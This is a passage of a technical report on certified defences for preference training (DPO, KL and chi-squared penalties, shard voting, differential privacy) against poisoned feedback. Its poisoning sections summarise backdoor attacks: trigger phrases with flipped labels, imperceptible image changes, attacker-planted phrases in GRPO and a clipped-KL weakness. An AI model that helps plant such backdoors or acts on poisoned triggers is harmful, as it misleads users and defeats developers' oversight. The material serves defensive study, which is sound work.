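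Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 49.95 percent of the time each and a dangerous answer C 0.1 percent of the time. Raters compare only A and B, and they prefer A 73 percent of the time. With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when A is 2.72 times as likely as B. A policy that gives A 73 percent of the time, B 26.9 percent and C 0.1 percent achieves this, and so does one that gives A 0.73 percent, B 0.27 percent and C 99 percent. The loss is the same for both, although the first is 0.11 nats from the reference and the second is 6.8 nats away. A certificate has to rule out the second policy, and the loss doesn't, even though a network that starts at the reference and takes small steps is unlikely to reach that policy by accident.

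On the responses that raters did compare, β limits the drift only if the labels disagree. The loss −log σ(m), where m is β times the log-ratio gap, keeps falling as m grows, so if every label on some kind of pair favors the same side, no finite m minimizes it. Reaching m = 5 takes a gap of 5 nats at β = 1 and 50 nats at β = 0.1. A larger β therefore slows the drift, but where it stops depends on how long training runs. An attacker who uses a trigger phrase creates this situation, because no honest pair contains the phrase and no honest label contradicts the corrupted ones. The parameter penalty in the version of DPO that Nika and colleagues analyze would stop this drift, but standard DPO lacks it.

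### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak even where training does apply it. They assume that raters compare responses drawn from the reference model. A reward model fitted to such data is accurate on average over the reference's responses. If the trained policy makes some response a thousand times likelier, the reward model's error on that response counts a thousand times as much. The coverage coefficient measures this amplification:

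C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so large values add little to it. A policy that raises the probability of a behavior from one in a million to 9.5 percent has a KL divergence of 1 nat but a coverage coefficient of about 9,000.

Earlier theory on linear models had shown that DPO and ordinary RLHF need more data the more poorly the data covers the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues wanted a guarantee that depends only on how well the data covers the policy one hopes to match. A method with this guarantee does about as well as any policy the data covers well, and never much worse than the reference model. They show with a counterexample that one popular fix, adding an imitation loss to DPO, doesn't provide this guarantee for realistic language models.

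Their own method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO has log z, with z = π/π_ref, χPO has z + log z. This corresponds to penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the average of the ratio itself, together with the KL divergence. The exact solution then satisfies

z + ln z = (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β,

where λ(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Under the KL penalty alone, the ratio z grows exponentially with the reward. Here it grows roughly in proportion to it.

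The paper is about honest data, but its solution also gives a much better cap against an attacker who writes every label. The ratios average to 1 over the reference's responses, so the smallest is at most 1. If all rewards lie within a range R, it follows that z + ln z ≤ 1 + R/β for every response, where z is that response's ratio.

| R/β | KL penalty alone | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
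| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 485 million | 18 |
| 100 | 10^43 | 96 |

*Largest factor by which training can raise a response's probability; own calculation for the exact optimum.*

At R/β = 100, the KL penalty gives no protection, while the combined penalty keeps a one-in-a-million behavior below one in 10,000. The combined penalty also improves the distance-from-clean guarantee. If corruption changes no reward by more than Δ, it can add at most 2Δ/β times the reference's rate to the probability of any behavior. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, that is ten times the reference's rate. Under the KL penalty alone, the same corruption could multiply the behavior's odds by 22,000.

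The improvement helps only against behavior that is rare under the reference, and its cap also holds back good answers that the reference seldom gives. It holds for the exact optimum, which χPO approaches through a loss on sampled pairs, as DPO does. Huang and colleagues prove a learning bound that assumes labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, so it allows for chance errors but not for an attacker. They also prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind when preferences don't come from any score, for example because the preferences are circular. In that case, a version based on repeated self-play needs the data to cover more.

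The same measure of coverage has since turned up in theory about ordinary RLHF. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the reward a policy seems to earn and the reward it really earns:

|difference| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policy's prompts and responses and those in the reward model's training data. If the prompts are the same, 1 + χ² is the coverage coefficient. In the example with a KL divergence of 1 nat, the multiplier is about 95. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then be wrong by the entire scale.

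This inequality holds whether the reward model's errors are accidental or malicious, which makes it more useful here than most learning bounds. However, the error on its right-hand side is measured against the true reward. Tang and colleagues point out that preference labels don't usually reveal the true reward, and a developer with poisoned labels would be in an even worse position.

### Estimated and clipped penalties

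In practice, training software estimates the KL term by averaging the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) over sampled responses. A few responses with extreme log-ratios can make this average very noisy, so implementations commonly clip each log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ.

Tang and colleagues split the resulting error into three parts: the sampling error, the error from the reward model, and the error from clipping. For rewards between 0 and 1, n prompts and K responses per prompt, the sampling error is with probability 1 − δ at most

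(1 + 2βτ) · ( √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK)) ).

With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1 and τ = 10, this is 0.21 at 95 percent confidence. Lowering τ to 5 reduces it to 0.14. More responses per prompt shrink only the second term, so they can't make up for too few prompts. More data doesn't reduce the clipping error, because that error comes from optimizing a different objective.

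That mismatch may be acceptable in exchange for stability in an honest run. It is a serious weakness against an attacker, because a response's penalty stops growing once its log-ratio passes τ. Suppose β = 0.1, τ = 5, and corrupted feedback gives a behavior found in one in a million of the reference's responses a reward 0.6 points higher than everything else. The best policy would show that behavior 0.04 percent of the time under the exact KL penalty and 86 percent of the time under the clipped penalty. Making the behavior rarer in the reference wouldn't help, since the clipped penalty is the same for one in a million as for one in a trillion.

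Training would still have to encounter the behavior before reinforcing it, and sampling a one-in-a-million response takes a while. An attacker who can insert examples of the behavior gets around this practical obstacle. A developer who wants the odds cap should either leave the log-ratios unclipped or keep the reward range well below βτ (0.5 points in this example).

Even without clipping, training can optimize something other than the stated objective because of how the software estimates the KL term. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis in which several common estimators gave biased gradients.

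### Training without the penalty

Some recent training recipes, such as DAPO, have no KL term to estimate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) mentions another, which trained a reasoning model with rule-based rewards. Dropping the term also saves the memory that a reference model would occupy.

Wang and colleagues make the more basic objection that if the learned reward is wrong, maximizing it close to the reference model is still maximizing the wrong thing. They call KL regularization a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad reward can do but doesn't fix the reward. They would rather correct the reward and let the policy move away from the reference.

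As an account of alignment quality, this seems right. It is less damaging to the idea of a certificate, which only has to limit the damage. Their own analysis contains such a limit. If h(y) is the size of the reward's error on a response, then for every λ > 0

average of h under π ≤ (1/λ) · [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log(average of e^(λh) under π_ref) ].

If the error is one point on one response in a million, setting λ to 13.8 bounds the average error at about 12 percent of a point when the policy's divergence from the reference model is 1 nat. This is the weaker form of the event-probability bound. The second term can be infinite if the error is heavy-tailed. Wang and colleagues use the divergence to measure how far a policy has drifted, and their method relies less on the reward as the drift grows.

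Their experiments suggest how far useful training can move a policy from the reference model. They trained a model with 500 million parameters against one reward model and judged it by a second one that training never used. Without a KL penalty, nine methods reached their best scores on the second model at divergences between 27 and 45 nats. Under the event-probability bound, a limit of 27.2 nats allows a policy to always do something the reference does only once in about 670 billion responses. A KL budget tight enough to rule out rare misbehavior would have stopped all nine runs long before their peaks. The method that corrects the reward did best, gaining 1.43 points, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard algorithms. Since no run included a KL penalty, the comparison can't show that correcting the reward beats penalizing drift.

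### What poisoning experiments found

Attack experiments test models trained in the usual way, with β around 0.1 and no limit on the reward. Most of these experiments use DPO.

*PoisonBench* (2024), an early benchmark for attacks on preference data, found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the size of the effect. Of the training methods it compared, the most resistant was IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss is lowest at a fixed, finite gap between the log-ratios of the two responses. This fits the explanation that DPO is vulnerable because its loss keeps falling as that gap grows. A DPO variant called rDPO, designed to handle noisy labels, was more vulnerable than DPO, so random noise and deliberate attacks evidently need different defenses.

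In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each on 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness. They poisoned some pairs by adding a trigger to the prompt and flipping the label. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 200 triggered prompts from 1 to 5. With 0.5 percent of the pairs poisoned (about 212), Llama 2 7B's rating after five passes through the data was 3.42 if the attacker chose the pairs well and 2.26 if the pairs were random. With 4 percent poisoned, the ratings were 4.24 and 3.43. At 0.1 percent, choosing the pairs made no difference. These results also first circulated in 2024, and the models are now old.

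With the chosen 0.5 percent, the rating rose with every pass, from 2.09 after the second to 2.61, 2.96 and 3.42 after the next three. It shows no sign of leveling off at a value set by β. This continued rise is what one would expect if no honest label opposes the trigger. The attack was far harder without a trigger. Even well-chosen flips had to make up 25 percent of the data to match the effect of flipping 50 percent at random.

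The paper's best-known claim is that DPO can be corrupted by poisoning only 0.5 percent of the data, while RLHF with a separate reward model takes at least 4 percent. The 4 percent figure comes from an earlier study by other researchers, so the comparison isn't controlled. When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO also needed about 4 percent for a strong effect. Most of the difference may come from how the attacker picks the pairs, although the earlier study tried picking them by reward gap and found no benefit. The label-flipping attacks of Kusaka and colleagues, which need fewer flips, suggest that even these percentages may overstate how much data an attacker must poison.

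*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines poisoning through ordinary users' feedback. In its DPO experiment, 10 percent of 2,000 pairs were poisoned to plant false knowledge. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the planted answer showed up in 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and 5 percent of free-form responses. A test of general knowledge showed no significant change. The effect was similar under KTO, which learns from single approvals and disapprovals instead of pairs. The paper concludes that the weakness comes from optimizing preferences relative to a reference policy. The experiments don't establish this, because both methods use a reference policy and neither was run without one.

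The most recent and most severe results come from *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026), which attacked models that answer questions about images. Jian and Yang mixed poisoned pairs into 12,283 clean ones and ran DPO for two passes with β = 0.1. With 2 percent poisoned, about 250 pairs, Qwen3-VL-2B described a red traffic light as green in 98.0 percent of 200 unseen test images, compared with 1.0 percent after clean training. It mistook one politician for another 79.8 percent of the time. Making it misreport the color of a car took more poisoned data, and succeeded 66.5 percent of the time with 5 percent poisoned. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed, and a larger model wasn't consistently harder to attack.

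All the labels in these poisoned pairs were correct. The attacker altered only the images, too slightly for a person to notice. Flipping labels instead worked about as well, at 98.5, 83.8 and 64.0 percent. A certificate based on the number of flipped labels wouldn't cover the image attack, which flips none. One based on the number of inserted pairs would, but it would have to tolerate about 250 of them.

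| Experiment | Training | Corrupted share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, Llama 2 7B | 0.5% of pairs, well chosen | Harmfulness 3.42 out of 5 on triggered prompts |
| *LLM Hypnosis* | DPO | 10% of pairs | Planted claims in 5% of free-form responses |
| Jian and Yang | DPO, Qwen3-VL-2B | 2% as many pairs as the clean set | Red light called green in 98% of images |

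### Changing β while the attack stays the same

One can test whether the penalty protects a model by holding an attack fixed and varying β. Two of these groups did so, and their results differ.

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with 4 and 5 percent of the pairs poisoned. They found that a lower β made the model more vulnerable, as measured by GPT-4's ratings and a clean reward model's scores. The theory predicts an effect in this direction, because the harmful answer is favored on triggered prompts and a smaller β amplifies that advantage.

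In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) found that a KL penalty of β = 0.01 or 0.1 gave "minimal defense" against an attacker and impaired ordinary learning. They studied a group of computers that train together with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. The computers share their responses, and the attacker controlled a quarter of the computers. Training rewarded correct, properly formatted answers to school mathematics problems. Without a KL penalty, the honest models learned within 40 training steps to put a phrase of the attacker's choosing into almost 100 percent of their answers.

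That result is consistent with the odds cap. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. For rewards of 0 and 1, this widens the range to at least 2 whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers. R/β is then at least 20 for the stronger penalty and 200 for the weaker one, which makes the cap so loose that it permits nearly any result.

The experiment exposes a different gap between theory and practice. The reward was the same for a correct answer with or without the phrase. *Wrong the Same Way* proved that exact KL-penalized training keeps the relative odds of equally rewarded responses the same as in the reference model, so a phrase that the reference almost never used should have stayed rare at any β. It spread because the training software treated the attacker's responses as if the model had written them, so the update was no longer a step toward the optimum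 that the theory describes. A developer who trains on outside responses has to check how the software handles them before relying on any bound derived from the closed form.

These experiments show that the customary penalty is not enough to protect against corrupted feedback. One successful attack would be enough to show this, and several succeeded against different kinds of models, with 0.5 to 5 percent of the data corrupted. They don't show what a much stronger penalty with bounded rewards would do. In the traffic-light attack, the odds of the false answer were about 4,900 times higher than in the cleanly trained model. If the reference model made the mistake equally rarely, the false answer would need a reward lead of 0.85 points to produce that change at β = 0.1, and 8.5 points at β = 1. With rewards clipped to a range of 2 points, the exact optimum at β = 1 could raise a 1 percent error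 rate to at most 6.9 percent, however the attacker changed the images or labels.

Neither group tested settings like these. Standard DPO can't use them because it has no separate reward to clip. A fair test would train a reward model on the poisoned pairs, clip its scores, optimize the policy on its own responses with an unclipped KL term, and measure misbehavior on triggered prompts.

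## Guarantees from splitting the data and voting

A developer can also limit the influence of corrupted records by training many models on separate pieces of the data and combining their outputs by vote. The guarantee doesn't depend on assumptions about the reward, the penalty or how close training comes to an optimum, so it covers standard DPO as developers run it. It is a distance-from-clean guarantee because it compares the vote after corruption with the vote the same procedure would have produced on clean data.

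### One record, one vote

In deep partition aggregation, the method of Levine and Feizi, a fixed rule assigns each training record to one of several disjoint shards. The developer trains one model on each shard and outputs the answer that most models give. The rule looks only at the record itself, so adding or removing one record never moves any other. Each such change therefore affects one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the leader survives any k changes when

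V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Suppose 20 models choose the first word of a reply, and 13 vote for "Sorry", 5 for "Sure" and 2 for "The". The result survives any three changed votes, because even if all three move from "Sorry" to "Sure", "Sorry" still leads by 10 to 8. A fourth such change produces a tie. Even when all 20 models agree, a vote among them can guarantee the result against at most nine changed votes, because a tenth can produce a tie. The limit is ten if the tie-breaking rule favors the original leader.

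The argument works in both directions, so a developer who has only the corrupted data can count the votes and, if the gap is large enough, conclude that clean data would have given the same answer. The proof requires each model to depend only on its own shard, so Levine and Feizi sort the records before training and fix the random seed.

A flipped preference counts as two changes only if the shard assignment depends on the label, so that a flip can move the pair to another shard. If the assignment depends only on the prompt and the two responses, a flip can change only one vote, and the unanimous vote above withstands nine flips instead of four.

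More shards allow a larger k but leave each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against nine changes with 50 shards, and the vote was 70 percent accurate. With 250 shards, the certificate fell to five changes and the accuracy to 56 percent, because the weaker models disagreed more. Results were far better when the attacker could change only labels, because every model could then learn visual features from all the images and use its own shard just for the labels. With 1,000 shards, they certified half of the test images against 392 label flips, at 89 percent accuracy.

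Preference training resembles this easier case, since every shard model starts from a reference model already trained on the language. But if an attacker has poisoned the reference model, every shard model inherits the poisoning, and the vote gives no protection against it.

When a model votes for neither of the two leading answers, a plain majority vote ignores which of the two it ranks higher. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes between the top two. Suppose the first round gives "Sorry" 9 votes, "Sure" 7 and "The" 4. That gap of 2 is too small to certify the result against even one change. If the four remaining models all rank "Sorry" above "Sure", the second round ends 13 to 7, which survives two changes. The attacker could instead try to knock "Sorry" out in the first round, or to get "The" into the second, so the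 certificate is one less than the fewest changes any of these routes requires. Here every route requires at least three, as long as "Sorry" also beats "The" comfortably head to head.

On three image datasets, the run-off raised the share of images with a certificate by up to three to five percentage points. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also improves on the plain vote, by letting shards overlap, but this multiplies the training time. In one comparison by Rezaei and colleagues, training took about 3 hours for the run-off and 47 hours for overlapping shards. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy on clean data because it counts votes even from models that have no good answer.

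### Stability, validity and a targeted vote count

An image classifier makes one choice from a short list, whereas a language model repeatedly chooses among some 50,000 tokens, and each choice depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged, so it no longer applies if an attacker can alter the first. A single important detail can also span several tokens.

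Most changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker certify validity (no specified harmful output) as well as stability (no changed token). The ordinary vote gap is enough to certify the stability of one token. Validity needs a different count, because an attacker who wants a particular token has to get it more votes than every other token, not just displace the one with the most votes.

Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the way to do this that changes the fewest votes. The attacker moves votes from the leading token to the target until the leader is tied with the next token, then takes from both, and so on until the target is ahead. Ghitu and Wicker prove that no other order requires fewer changes. In the table, the attacker wants the reply to begin with "Sure".

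| Votes changed | "I" | "You" | "It" | "Sure" (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

*Invented numbers; own calculation.*

The attacker needs five changes, so validity holds against four. Stability holds against only one, because two changes are enough to put "You" ahead of "I". Comparing "Sure" with the leader alone would give a gap of 8 and a certificate of three. Counting the other rival raises the certificate to four. The formula printed in the paper also includes the target's starting vote. It gives 6 here, which would overstate the protection. The discrepancy disappears when no model votes for the target at the start.

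### Longer texts and several prompts

To certify several tokens, the models vote on the first, add the winner to their shared text, and vote on the next. If k changes can't alter the first token, the models vote on the second using the same text as they would without the changes, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The certificate for the whole sequence is the smallest of its tokens' certificates. If four tokens survive 9, 6, 4 and 7 changes, the sequence survives 4. The attacker doesn't need to corrupt more records for each token, since a corrupted model can cast a bad vote at every position.

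For validity, the developer gives the models the beginning of a harmful text and checks whether an attacker could make the next harmful token win the vote. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest certificate. A single token that the attacker can't make win would be enough to rule out one complete harmful sentence. The smallest certificate is stricter because it also covers a response that has already started to turn harmful.

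Either way, the developer has to list the harmful texts in advance, and a certificate against one sentence doesn't cover the same advice worded differently. The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues could avoid this problem, since its bound holds for any set of unsafe responses. With 20 shard models and nine corrupted records, at least 11 models are untouched, and the bound could depend only on those 11, though the method would sometimes abstain.

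Voting on every token is slow because all the models have to wait for each result. In phrase-level certification, each model writes several tokens on its own, and identical phrases count as the same vote. Longer phrases mean fewer rounds of voting but smaller margins, because phrases that differ by one word count as different votes. With five-token phrases, Ghitu and Wicker got validity guarantees similar to those for single tokens at about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases in a response were often more robust than early ones because the models converged on stock refusals.

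Their last certificate covers several prompts or turns of a conversation together. If a user asks "Are you sure?", the attacker has to corrupt both the first answer and the second with the same set of poisoned records. The calculation, which extends one from *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), treats the attack as an optimization problem in which the attacker distributes K records among the shards. Each corrupted shard can then vote for the attacker's target on every prompt. This narrows the gap by two if the shard's model had voted for a leading answer, by one if it had voted for some other answer, and not at all if it had already voted for the target. The solution gives the largest share of prompts that one attack can change, and the rest are safe.

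This guarantee concerns a group of prompts. An attacker who cares about only one prompt can concentrate every record on it, and then only that prompt's certificate applies.

### Results for preference training

Ghitu and Wicker tested their certificates on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They split it into 20 shards and trained three small models on each shard with DPO at β = 0.1. They used helpful but potentially unsafe responses as targets for the validity tests. They paid special attention to the first token, since a reply that begins with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" often goes on to comply.

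| Measure | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable, plain vote | 94.6% / 45.5% | 86.3% / 9.6% | 91.8% / 22.5% |
| First token stable, run-off | 100% / 62.0% | 100% / 42.4% | 100% / 53.9% |
| Stable length in tokens, plain vote | 6.1 / 0.5 | 5.8 / 0.3 | 6.3 / 0.5 |
| Stable length in tokens, run-off | 8.1 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.8 | 8.0 / 1.3 |
| First token valid | 100% / 54.8% | 100% / 26.2% | 100% / 38.6% |
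| Valid length in tokens | 20.8 / 9.2 | 20.5 / 8.2 | 25.4 / 8.6 |

*Each cell gives the result for k = 1, then for k = 9. Percentages are shares of test prompts, and lengths are averages.*

With the plain vote, a result survives nine changes only if the vote is unanimous, or 19 to 1 with a favorable tie-break. The 20 OLMo models were thus almost unanimous about the first token on 45.5 percent of prompts, and the Gemma models on fewer than one in ten. The run-off helped considerably, but the certified text at k = 9 was still only about one token long. At k = 1 it was about eight tokens, which may cover the opening of a refusal but not the substance of an answer.

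The validity guarantee covered more tokens. One corrupted record couldn't steer the models along a harmful response for the first 20 to 25 tokens, on average, and nine corrupted records couldn't do so for the first eight or nine tokens.

The certificate for groups of prompts made the largest difference to validity. For batches of 100 prompts and k = 9, it certified the first token on 93 to 99 percent of prompts and raised the average valid length to between 21 and 23 tokens. These figures are limits on how many prompts an attacker can corrupt at once. For an attacker targeting a single prompt, the 26 to 55 percent in the table still applies. For stability, the group certificate added at most nine percentage points to the plain vote's first-token figures, and almost nothing at k = 9.

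### Nine records out of 160,800

With 20 shards, the vote certifies about nine changes, however large the dataset is. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs if we add the sizes of its four parts in *CLHA* (2024), and *RLTHF* (2025) gives a rounded total of 161,000. Nine records are 0.0056 percent of the data, and doubling the honest data would halve that share. The attacks on DPO in the previous section succeeded with 200 to 250 poisoned pairs, well above the certified limit.

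To survive k changes, even a unanimous vote needs at least 2k + 1 shards. The table applies this to HH-RLHF.

| Changes to survive | Share of the data | Shards needed | Pairs per shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.006% | 19 | 8,463 |
| 250 | 0.16% | 501 | 321 |
| 804 | 0.5% | 1,609 | 100 |
| 1,608 | 1% | 3,217 | 50 |
| 8,040 | 5% | 16,081 | 10 |

*Own calculation, for a unanimous vote.*

If the attacker controls a fixed fraction α of the records, each shard must hold fewer than 1/(2α) records for the guarantee to apply, whatever the size of the dataset. At 1 percent, every model has to learn the honest preferences from fewer than 50 pairs. Collecting more data increases the number of models that vote but doesn't make any of them better.

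A better method may not be able to avoid this. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get a prediction right, then when trained on N examples it can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, deep partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness.

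A second experiment by Ghitu and Wicker shows that small shards can be enough for a simple task. They split 50,000 examples of correct software tool calls into 500 shards of 100. They then trained a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each shard, with supervised learning, to choose which of 150 tools to call. The median certificate was 249 records, or 0.5 percent of the data. That is almost the maximum for 500 voters, so nearly all the models must have agreed on the typical call.

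Validity certificates also work unusually well for tool calls. The list of possible calls is short, so the developer can treat every call except the chosen one as harmful without missing any.

The vote picked the correct tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before training. The certificates protect wrong calls as firmly as right ones. The comparison leaves out a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all in parallel would take 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware. Adapting only the last three of the model's 16 layers made the vote about six times faster, since the models could share the other 13, but it reduced accuracy to 54 percent and the median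 certificate to 163 records.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised training is substantially more secure than DPO. They may be right, but their two experiments also differ in task, number of shards and output length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

All these certificates assume that one bad record gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues argue that this assumption makes the guarantees against flipped labels much too conservative. They get better guarantees by analyzing the internals of the shard models.

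The KL penalty could help here, because it limits how far one flip can move a model. Under the direct bound derived earlier for linear rewards, with B = 1, full coverage and ten features, one flip in a shard of 8,040 pairs at β = 1 changes the log-probability of any response by at most 0.047 nats. If the winning first token leads every other by one nat in each of 20 models, an attacker needs at least 22 flips to change one vote and 220 to force a tie, so the certified number of flips rises from nine to 219. With 4,096 features, however, the bound for a single flip is 19 nats, and there is no improvement. This calculation is original to this report and, like the bound it uses, requires exact KL-penalized training.

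### Fewer successful attacks, and perhaps less learning

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their ensembles, poisoning 10 percent of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen company, person or topic when a trigger was present. They compared a single model trained on all the data with the vote of 20 shard models, using three models, four targets and two sampling temperatures. The vote did better in all 24 comparisons. The attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9 percent. In the same comparison, it succeeded 5.7 percent of the time against the vote, its highest rate against any ensemble.

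The certificate can't explain this result because it covers only nine pairs, while ten percent of HH-RLHF is about 16,000 pairs, or about 800 per shard. One likely reason for the result is that voting suppresses whatever each model does less than half the time. If 20 models each independently produce a word with a probability of 30 percent, the word wins a majority only 1.7 percent of the time. At a probability of 70 percent, it wins 95 percent of the time, so voting would help a stronger attack that succeeds in most shards.

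Another possible reason is that the shard models learned less. To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard model for 250. The first 100 of those 250 steps were a warm-up at a reduced learning rate. Models that barely move from the reference learn less from both corrupted and honest feedback. The paper reports results on certificates and attacks, but not on how well the ensembles learned the honest preferences.

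A very large β would have the same effect, producing a perfect certificate with no alignment. This is this report's inference from the odds cap, not a finding of Ghitu and Wicker. Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous request with "Sure" 80 percent of the time and with "Sorry" 10 percent, no other opening is more common than "Sorry", and each shard model votes for its most likely first token. The cap limits any change in the ratio between two openings to a factor of e^(R/β), so when R/β is below ln 8, about 2.08, "Sure" remains the most likely opening in every shard model. The vote for "Sure" is then 20 to 0, and it would stay 20 to 0 if an attacker rewrote the whole dataset or if every honest rater in it preferred refusals.

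A high rate of certified prompts can therefore mean either that the models learned the same thing from different data or that they learned nothing. Ghitu and Wicker saw a mild form of this problem. They attributed the robustness of later phrases partly to stock refusals, which became more common as the data per shard shrank. A developer could tell the two cases apart by counting only the certified prompts where the vote differs from the reference model's answer.

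### Corrupt suppliers

Random sharding is a poor defense when one supplier is corrupt, because it spreads that supplier's records over every shard. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) point out that a corruption budget counted in records doesn't account for this threat, and they train one model per source instead. If the models from seven suppliers all voted the same way, the majority result would survive three corrupt suppliers, however many records each contributed. The developer has to know which supplier each record came from, and each supplier's data has to be good enough to train a model by itself.

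Narang and colleagues prove that training a single model with a KL penalty toward each source model, which might take less compute, averages the source models and doesn't require them to agree. Suppose a harmful token has a probability of 0.1 percent in one source model, while a corrupt source has raised it to 10 percent in another. The policy closest to both gives the token a probability of 1.0 percent or 5.1 percent, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. Taking the lower of the two models' probabilities for each token and rescaling gives 0.11 percent, so one unaffected model is enough to block nearly all of the increase.

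Narang and colleagues tested a variant of this minimum rule in which a token's probability differs from the original model's only if every source model moved it in the same direction. They combined four models that had all learned to classify users' requests. Up to three had also learned to give bad medical advice, and a majority vote can't reliably resist three bad models out of four. The combined model classified 86 to 88 percent of requests correctly, compared with 66 percent for the original model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5 to 5 percent of test responses.

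When all sources must agree, a single source that lacks a useful behavior can block it. When one of four sources didn't teach a harmless habit that the other three shared, the minimum rule removed the habit completely. Requiring agreement among only three sources restored it in 104 of 128 responses. But in the medical test, the same relaxed rule produced 1, 13 and 36 bad responses out of 80 with one, two and three bad models, respectively.

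These results are experimental, come from supervised training, and have no certificate. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor posing as several suppliers could fake agreement, and they haven't tested suppliers who know the rule and adapt to it.

Their method does avoid the slow responses of voting. They use the combined models only to write new training responses, then train a single fresh model on those. This final model behaved almost exactly like the combination and runs at the speed of one model. The same step could in principle preserve a vote certificate. If the prompts are trustworthy and every token of every new response stays the same under k changes, the attack changes neither the final model's training text nor the model itself. Few responses would meet that condition on HH-RLHF, where certified lengths are about eight tokens at k = 1.

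## Guarantees from differential privacy with added noise

A developer can add random noise to every record so that no single record has much effect on the finished model. The certificate holds for any model and any training method, including standard DPO. Unlike splitting the data, which confines a corrupted record to one of several models, this method requires only one training run. However, the noise obscures honest and false feedback equally.

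### Flipping labels on purpose

Randomized response is the simplest way to add the noise. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 to encourage truthful answers to survey questions. For preference data, it keeps each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. With ε = 1.1, it keeps about three labels in four. Flipping the true label changes the probability of any recorded label by at most a factor of e^ε, so the recorded labels satisfy label differential privacy.

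The developer then trains on the recorded labels. As Weng, He and Zhou (2025) point out in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, nothing done after the flipping can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the raw labels. Developers often use the raw labels, without any noise, when they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before running DPO. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, avoid this by fine-tuning on both responses of every pair. Choosing the best version of a model by its score on raw labels would also break the guarantee.

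### From privacy to a limit on harm

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed how a privacy guarantee limits poisoning. Let harm be any non-negative measure of how bad a trained model is, such as the share of dangerous requests it complies with. If training is ε-differentially private, then

expected harm after k corruptions ≤ e^(kε) · expected harm on clean data.

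The proof for one corrupted record starts with the set of all models whose harm exceeds some level a. Differential privacy ensures that changing one record raises the probability that training produces a model in that set by at most a factor of e^ε. Integrating this probability over all levels a gives the expected harm, so the expected harm also rises by at most e^ε. Repeating the argument for k corrupted records gives a factor of at most e^(kε). To multiply the expected harm by τ, an attacker therefore has to corrupt at least (ln τ)/ε records.

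The bound holds even if harm is heavy-tailed, provided expected harm on clean data is finite. Kwa and colleagues proved that a limit on KL divergence does not give this protection.

The expected value is an average over the noise, but a developer who trains once gets a single draw. If clean data would produce a dangerous model in one training run out of 1,000, a certificate with a factor of 10 allows corrupted feedback to raise that rate to one in 100. The certificate doesn't limit how dangerous that model is.

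Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. The attacks worked when they altered enough records, but they did less damage than the theorem allows. The theorem may overestimate the possible damage, or better attacks may exist.

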